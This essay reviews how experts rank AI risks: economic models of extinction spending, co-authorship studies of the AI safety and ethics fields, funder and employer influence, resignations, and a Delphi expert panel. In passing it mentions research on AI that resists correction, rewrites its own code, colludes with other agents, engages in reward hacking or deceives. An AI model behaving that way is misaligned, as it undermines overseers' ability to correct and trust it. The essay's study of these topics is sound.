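With 1% impatience, a γ of 2 and 2% growth, the discount rate is 5%. Growth is a much weaker reason to discount future deaths than future money, since being richer does not make someone's life less valuable. Many philosophers and some economists reject impatience as a reason to discount other people's lives. The economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

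A lower discount rate generally makes distant catastrophes rank higher, but Jones found an exception when AI lengthens lives. With a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 2 and AI that brings infinite consumption, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future people would enjoy longer lives.

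Discounting has much less effect on the rankings of people who expect a catastrophe soon. Even at a discount rate of 3% a year, a death ten years from now counts about three-quarters as much as a death today, so people who fear an AI disaster in the 2030s can accept ordinary discount rates and still rank it first.

### Spending to prevent extinction

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes this argument without counting future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones's main example assumes that the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, that spending could remove up to half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable half. In that case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every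 year for a decade.

Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. But in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Under the assumptions in his main example, spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.24%. An economist who accepts this model and puts the risk at 0.2% would therefore recommend spending nothing, while one who accepts it and puts the risk at 1% would recommend spending nearly a sixth of output.

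Jones concludes that society is very likely spending too little on safety. Other economists who take extinction seriously disagree about how to reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that faster growth may be safer, because a richer society spends more on safety and gets through the dangerous period sooner.

### Objections to the models

The risk figures are the easiest part of Jones's papers to criticise. He describes the 1% and 2% in the first paper as "completely made up", and the second also assumes how effective safety spending is. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that precise numbers in extinction forecasts disguise speculation, and their complaint applies to both papers. Jones presents the first paper as a way to see which assumptions matter. That is a fair defence of the first paper but a weaker one of the second, which recommends an amount to spend.

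The $10 million figure may not suit extinction either, because it comes largely from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous work. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. In one of his examples, the preference for longer lives means that doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk of human extinction. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject adding up welfare this way.

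The first model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* considers pauses, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that a pause is the best choice for some parameter values.

A more basic limitation is that everyone in Jones's models has the same income and shares equally in growth. If most of the gains went to people who are already rich, growth would add much less to total wellbeing, and the case for accepting a risk of extinction would be weaker. The models also leave out job losses and monopolies, so economists cannot use them to judge whether the next dollar should go to retraining workers or to alignment research.

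## Co-authors, employers and funders

Researchers' co-authors, employers and funders could influence which AI risks they study and which they fear most. AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly co-author papers with others in their own field, although the best-known study of this probably overstates how separate the two fields are. There is less evidence that employers or funders change how anyone ranks risks, and much of that evidence could equally be explained by people choosing employers and funders who share their views.

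### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between safety and ethics by looking at who publishes together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" or "existential risk", or one of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" or "predictive policing". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

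If all of a paper's matching keywords came from the safety list, it counted as pure safety. If all came from the ethics list, it counted as pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, using all of each person's papers:

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
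| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same group, either safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, they found a homophily of 83.1%.

Some of those matches would occur by chance, so they compared the result with two kinds of randomised network, called null models. One keeps every co-author link but shuffles the labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes who is linked to whom. Homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in either.

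Fifty-one percent of repeat authors were classed as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities. But the keywords make crossing over look easier than it is. The ethics list includes "misinformation" and "copyright", and the safety list includes "explainability", so a safety researcher who once wrote about misinformation would count as mixed.

The 83.1% figure also seems to hide these people. Under this scheme, the keywords in a joint paper count towards both authors' labels, so a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never be co-authors. Yet 16.9% of the links cross between the groups, so the calculation must have placed mixed authors on one side or the other. Someone who works almost equally on robustness and fairness could therefore count simply as a safety researcher.

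Labeling authors by their papers also automatically produces some homophily. Suppose two people have each written three papers, including one together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If each author gets the label of most of their papers, the two will match 62.5% of the time, because their joint paper counts for both. Shuffled labels would match only about half the time. The null models remove this effect, so they make the real network look more divided than it is. A better test would shuffle the keywords among the papers and then relabel the authors.

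Even a corrected figure would need to be compared with figures for other pairs of fields, because researchers usually write with people who share their interests. Computer vision researchers and language researchers might look just as separate from each other as safety and ethics researchers do.

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety researchers to ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowers this only to 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who link most of the network together, and very little from the divide between safety and ethics.

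The lengths of these chains suggest a modest separation between the fields. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. However, they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another. Within seven links, pairs from different fields are about as likely to be connected as pairs from the same field.

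### What safety papers study

The choice of keywords also determines what counts as safety research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following the references of influential papers, and reviewed 383 in total. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, including AI that rewrites its own code or resists correction, and contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

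In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way to reduce a risk. She argues that AI safety is the latest branch of safety engineering, after fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and that lawmakers should focus on observable failures. In her account, existential risk would remain a legitimate subject but would not define the field.

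The review is good evidence that most published work on safe and robust AI is not about extinction, but weaker evidence about the people in the public dispute. Its search terms pick up ordinary reliability engineering by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many people worried about extinction publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A paper's topic also doesn't show its author's motive, since someone can study reward hacking because they fear extinction without mentioning that fear.

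In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly corrected this by adding papers from 35 organisations, including the main AI companies, and from individual safety researchers. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two largest AI ethics conferences. Some risks appeared almost entirely in one set. Safety papers covered AI agents that collude or improve themselves, and outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards. Ethics papers covered management by algorithm, data collection without consent, and decisions that people cannot appeal.

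Other risks appeared in both sets, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The titles and abstracts also became more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making all papers sound alike.

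These studies show what people work on and with whom, which is only indirect evidence of what they fear. A researcher may consider engineered pandemics the greatest danger and still study biased hiring software because that is where their skills are useful.

### Companies and universities

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' worries to differ by employer, as the incentives explanation predicts, and compared company researchers with those at universities and research organisations. When asked for their greatest worry about AI, 7% of company researchers named hype, compared with 4% of the others. The figures were 9% and 7% for jobs, and 0% and 2% for environmental harm.

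Gaps as large as those for hype and the environment would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 tries. The gap for jobs is less certain because the paper gives no such figure for it, and with 51 categories of answers, two or three would probably show a significant difference by chance.

Only one of these results fits the idea that employees play down the harms their employers cause. AI companies use a lot of electricity, and their researchers hardly ever named the environment as a worry. But many companies profit from hype and from selling automation, and company researchers named both worries more often, possibly because they see exaggerated sales claims and automation projects more often.

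Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if incentives mattered. But 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics said AI companies should train only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. That difference was not significant, although companies have an obvious financial interest in the question. The sectors also did not differ significantly on how AI affects different groups in society, or on whether most people understand its risks.

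O'Donovan and colleagues report no gap between sectors in worry about existential risk, alignment or bias, although they did not publish the full comparison. The gaps they do report are small. Whether people named hype depended much more on whether they thought AGI was inevitable than on where they worked.

Two other surveys had similar results. LEAP's industry staff made much the same forecasts as its other experts. In Field's small survey, people in industry mostly agreed with academics, while safety researchers differed from both groups. None of these surveys isolates the few companies that build the most advanced models, where incentives may be strongest.

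Employers differ more clearly in what they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now give attention to research on ethics and bias.

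They also searched for papers on particular risks, dividing credit for joint papers between institutions. Misinformation and related abuses such as phishing appeared in 53 university papers (about 1.5% of the universities' output) and eight company papers (about 0.5% of the companies'). Factual mistakes and coding errors appeared in 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with companies favouring research on faults that annoy their customers over research on harms to other people.

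Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk. For example, a company might avoid studying bias because the results could help someone sue it, or study alignment because its founders already feared extinction when they started it. Published papers cannot show which motive explains a company's choices, and they may not cover everything companies study. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping results from competitors.

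### Who pays for the research

Philanthropists connected to effective altruism have paid for much of the research on severe risks from AI. *Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, roughly estimates outside funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million. About 60% of it came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, though the blog's figure of $50–63 million for the foundation implies a share closer to half. Either way, a researcher who disagreed with this funder would have had far fewer places to apply for funding.

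Shared ideas, as well as money, hold the community together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how people enter the community and come to share those ideas. In its example, a student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI. Career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions then reinforce the same values and methods.

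In that example, the student holds the views before receiving any salary or grant, which fits selection better than incentives. But funders can still affect how many such students there are. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and its grants strengthened and expanded the community. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year, yet Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still strong. Its members evidently didn't hold their views just for Bankman-Fried's money, although other funders with similar concerns remained.

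Grants also seem to be a poor guide to which safety topics researchers choose. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. This may be partly because AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, whose salaries a count of grants would miss. The post also reports that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the field may depend less on a few donors than it used to.

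Company money is common in ethics research and in machine learning generally. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 33 who had published on AI ethics, and 19 of these (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. The share was the same among all professors working on AI, so the ethics researchers were no more or less independent than their colleagues. Google also sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years.

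Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for research that drew attention away from smoking. Lawsuits later produced documents showing what the tobacco companies had intended, but no comparable documents exist for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will adjust their projects to what a company is likely to support, for example by treating fairness as a mathematical problem. They do not claim that the companies mean to corrupt anyone. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that conflicts of interest often influence people without their noticing, and that people justify their choices afterwards.

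Money could plausibly affect rankings in this way, but Abdalla and Abdalla counted sources of funding and did not check whether funded professors wrote anything different from unfunded ones. Such a check would be difficult because, once they included doctoral funding and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial connection to a large technology company, leaving one person for comparison.

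There is better evidence that companies try to influence what their own staff publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain topics. An instruction like that can change what scientists write without changing what they believe.

The funders of research about the divide also have interests of their own. British public research bodies supported the UCL survey as part of a project called Public Voices in AI, and the survey report ends by calling for more public dialogue. It describes AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, as an organisation focused on existential risk. Each survey produced a headline that suited its organisers' interests, but the differences between their questions are enough to explain the different results. If funding had an effect, it was most likely on the choice of questions.

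How funders made their money does not reliably predict what research they support. The Omidyar Network, founded by the creator of eBay, helped fund Strauss and colleagues' criticism of AI companies. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the 2025 review, which argues against equating AI safety with extinction. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, however, is a major funder of work on severe risks.

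A direct test would be to ask people with different funders to rank the same list of risks, and none of these studies did that. Even a clear correlation between funders and rankings would not show whether the grants had changed anyone's mind, because a foundation worried about extinction will naturally choose applicants who share its concern.

### Staff who resign and staff who stay

The same problem arises with employers. People may choose companies that share their views, or a company's incentives may change what its employees believe or are willing to say. Resignations in 2026 offer some evidence about both.

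On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

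David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, and that he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". In the essay, he called for safety standards as rigorous as those of nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument in the essay that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures.

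Coxon's case counts against a strong version of the incentives explanation. Coxon was employed to make models more capable and so had an incentive to believe the work was safe, but concluded that it was not. Quitting also meant giving up a salary, so the warning is harder to dismiss as self-serving than one from a chief executive. But it is unclear when Coxon came to this view, and jobs like this one could still make many other people less worried.

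Resignations also create a selection effect. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers think the company is reckless. If ten of the 40 resign, the share among those who remain falls from 40% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. A later survey would find the company's researchers less worried than before, and readers could easily but mistakenly conclude that working there had reassured them.

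Robinson's case may be more relevant to what employees are willing to say. The public criticism came with Robinson's departure, as one would expect if employees hold back while still employed. Alternatively, Robinson's views may have changed recently. According to Bot Mutiny, the essay cited the Hugging Face breach, which had happened only that July.

Hubinger's reply shows that employees do not always hold back, at least if they are senior and work for a company that allows such statements. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are stronger evidence, because they publicly supported work on ways to slow AI development and kept their jobs. Selection probably also plays a part, since companies hire alignment researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and people who consider those dangers serious are more likely to apply.

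Hubinger and Coxon also show that a shared view of the danger does little to determine what someone does about it. They worked for the same company and agreed that its conduct was a gamble, yet Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Someone who stays may believe they can do more to reduce the risk from inside, which is more a judgment about priorities than a forecast. The people who resigned also had different complaints. Coxon feared superintelligence, while Robinson criticized haste and repeated failures, which would be a familiar complaint to a safety engineer in any industry.

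A few cases cannot show how common any of this is. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, introduced Robinson as the latest technology employee to quit over AI safety. But news outlets have little reason to report on people who are happy to stay, or who leave quietly for a better salary.

Asking the same people to rank risks before and after they change jobs would give better evidence. If their answers were already different before the move, that would suggest selection, while a change only afterwards would suggest the new job influenced them. Asking some employees anonymously and others by name would show how far employers influence what people say without changing what they think. LEAP could try the first test, since it surveys the same experts repeatedly and knows where they worked when they joined. However, only a few are likely to move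 between a university and an AI company in a given year.

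## A panel of 272 experts using one scale of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the closest thing to a test of whether experts agree more once they share a definition of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland published the study in June 2026. Its 272 experts rated AI risks ranging from discrimination to misaligned AI on one five-level scale. They put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for most of the risks, but "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

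### Recruitment and the three rounds

The team invited 826 people directly, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The team found the others through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Many panellists are also co-authors of the study. They range from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to one at the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs a public database of AI incidents.

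This was a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. One expert first rated schools "minimally vulnerable" to failures among interacting AI agents, but changed this to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Others kept their ratings after reading similar feedback and explained why.

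The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that MIT researchers had distilled from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but do nothing more about AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

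### The most severe risks

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: AI that can deceive, hack or design weapons | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics: a race that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
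| Weapons and cyberattacks: people using AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation: control and wealth going to the owners of powerful AI | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information: AI that spreads errors without anyone intending it | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The order within this group means little because the averages differ by only 0.05 points. The intervals show how much the results might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how accurate the experts are.

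The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: three from the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The risks that remain after mitigation therefore include more of the concerns that economists and social scientists usually raise. In their comments, experts described inequality as deeply entrenched and expected data centres to keep using a lot of energy.

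The researchers did not ask the experts for an overall probability of catastrophe, and in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) they warn against adding up the probabilities for each risk. The categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different names, the overall chance could be little more than 21.5%.

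Average severity is also a poor measure of expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the team numbered the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm, defined as a loss of $1 million to $100 million, scores 3. A risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm also scores 3, but its expected loss is at least $50 billion, or 500 times the maximum loss from the first risk.

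The choice between ranking risks by average severity and by chance of catastrophe matters for the dispute between ethics and safety. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17%, higher than for false information, but misaligned AI was not among the top five risks by average severity. Someone who cares most about the worst outcomes should therefore rank the risks by chance of catastrophe.

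### Whether specialists inflate their own risks

Experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise. Lack of transparency had the most raters, 163, and environmental harm the fewest, 34. One person can noticeably change the result in a small group. If one rater raised their estimate of the chance of an environmental catastrophe from 10% to 100%, the average would rise by 2.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.6 points for the same change on lack of transparency.

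This arrangement keeps people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but it also makes exaggeration harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about risks in their own areas, and no outsiders rated the severity of the same risks. If all specialists exaggerated equally, the probabilities would be too high but the ranking could still be right. The groups of specialists also overlapped, since the average expert claimed expertise in between eight and nine of the 24 risks.

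The question about top concerns provides an indirect check, because all 272 experts could choose up to three risks from the full list. Their choices were widely dispersed:

| Top concern | Share who chose it | Experts who claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 80 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% | 96 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 112 |
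| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 120 |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top choice was only about twice as popular as chance would predict. Lack of transparency and governance failure had the most specialists, 163 and 155, but neither made the top five. This is evidence against experts simply promoting their own subjects, although someone with eight specialties could still have chosen the three most alarming.

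A better check would compare how often specialists and non-specialists chose each risk. The study's supplements give the number of specialists but do not break down the answers by expertise, and MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the public charts, includes no such comparison. The team has posted its data online, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison. Without it, the study cannot show whether ethics and alignment researchers agree more when they use the same scale.

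Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. The 111 specialists who rated its severity may be less worried than everyone else, but the scale probably also contributes to the gap, because it has no category for emotional dependence on AI, weaker social ties or fading judgment, all of which overreliance includes. One expert who chose it as a top concern feared a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment".

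Harm to AI systems themselves had no category either. The team asked about it but left the answers out of its main charts because experts had struggled to apply the scale.

### One scale for deaths, money and democracy

The team adapted its scale from the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and from work by Simon Mylius. It covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

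| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. That threshold, $100 billion, is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which would count only as "severe". The scale may instead understate harm to democracy, since the researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. If so, a $100 billion loss and permanent authoritarian rule could both fall in the top category while differing in size by a factor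 of 10,000.

MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it passes any one threshold, and the financial threshold is often the easiest to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI fraud has a 40% chance of costing $150 billion and an AI-assisted epidemic has a 10% chance of killing two million people. Fraud would rank first by chance of catastrophe, even though its expected cost is $60 billion and the epidemic's is $2 trillion.

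The lower levels have the same problem. The families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lost on the order of €1 billion, which makes the scandal "severe", the same rating a disaster that killed 900,000 people would get. Someone who thinks rights matter more than money might also object that the scandal is rated "severe" because of the financial losses, since rights violations affecting thousands of people count only as "substantial".

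Experts also seem to have interpreted the financial threshold differently. One divided $100 billion by the five years of the study and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. GovAI estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, so under this interpretation a 4% increase caused by AI would count as a catastrophe. The average probability of 21% suggests that many other raters had a single huge attack or mass deaths in mind. But the same average could come from a fifth of the raters considering a catastrophe certain and the rest considering it impossible.

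The team originally set the financial threshold even lower, at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found this too low because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap in the scale, and one panellist asked where to put a loss between the two figures. The same person pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, this would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole became richer.

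That objection is partly about the baseline, meaning what the harm is compared with, which the survey did not specify. Another panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that they miss out on transplants. The formula may cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year compared with a more accurate blood test. But if those patients could not have afforded the blood test, it is less clear how many deaths the formula causes.

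### How far to trust the probabilities

After Slattery (2026), a co-author, announced the study in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo raised a related criticism. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of these harms, not just AI. If the change would be small, AI might have become associated with old dangers without making them worse. The survey asked about harm from AI, so a careful expert would leave out fraud or disinformation that would have happened anyway. But one panellist's evidence of a catastrophe included the total cost of misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests that not every expert left out such harm.

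A more general objection is that the panelists are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts. The researchers accept that such people often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that worried experts may have been more likely to volunteer. They reply that generalists don't know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They also say the results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. By that loose standard, 15% and 1.5% are consistent, although only 15% is above the 10% line in the study's headline result.

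As a rough comparison, experts on the LEAP panel gave about a 31% chance that by 2035 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Its members could also count damage to democracy or privacy, and losses that build up gradually, so the two panels may disagree less about the future than they appear to.

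Much also depends on the 10% line. In the paper, the researchers describe it as a reference point and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. But they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American guidelines on dam safety. In the press release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is convincing for a million deaths but much weaker for $100 billion in losses, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

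Although the study's title mentions prioritisation, the panel did not judge which policies would work or what they would cost. The two scenarios give only a hint of which risks are easier to reduce. Experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half and from power centralisation by about two-fifths, so they may consider competitive dynamics easier to fix. However, the team deliberately kept its description of mitigations short, and experts may have imagined very different policies. The researchers suggest that decision-makers may want to focus on risks that are both severe and possible to reduce. They add that a catastrophic risk nobody can effectively mitigate might call for a different approach, such as restricting deployment or halting frontier development.

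### Where the panel still disagreed

After three rounds, experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, although their average severity ratings clustered around "substantial". They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems, which have little historical record, than about risks such as cybercrime. Everyone considered the same five years, so different time horizons cannot explain these disagreements.

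Different expectations of AI probably explain some of the disagreement. In the comments on misalignment, one expert predicted that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and considered a catastrophe quite likely without further safeguards. Another expected many narrow systems to fail in smaller ways, and so gave more weight to the middle of the scale. A third doubted that AI tools could form their own goals yet. The experts answered before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which might have changed some of their answers.

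The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Experts generally considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible. The team defined consensus mainly as 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This was so even though the standard is stricter at the top of the scale, where only two of the five possible answers fall within a point of the median, than in the middle, where three do.

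The researchers call the disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They call the disagreement about responsibility largely normative, because it depends on how people think blame and duties should be shared. Two panellists made arguments about responsibility that more data on unemployment or fraud would not settle. One argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for protecting call-centre workers than makers of solar panels are for protecting coal miners. The other thought governments had only minimal responsibility for AI fraud, just as judges are not responsible for the crimes they try.

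The distinction is useful, but the comments show that some of the supposedly empirical disagreement was about words. For example, when criminals attack an AI system, "vulnerable" could include the user who loses money or only the company whose system was broken into. One expert chose the company, because the question seemed to be about exposure to the attack and not about who suffers in the end. The severity ratings also mix facts and values. The researchers ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, which is not something anyone can forecast.

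Anonymous rounds make it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, but panellists who read an opposing argument could not question the person who wrote it or agree with them on what evidence would change both their minds. The researchers therefore suggest adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, for the disputes that the Delphi method could not resolve.

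## A structured debate between concerned and sceptical experts

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction. After eight weeks of reading and argument, each side could explain the other's reasoning, but their median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. The project followed a larger tournament in which few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

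### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

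These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, and suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when nobody will score the forecast soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

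The first of those findings has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also make ordinary short-range forecasts. That expectation doesn't as easily explain why someone would misjudge what other people think.

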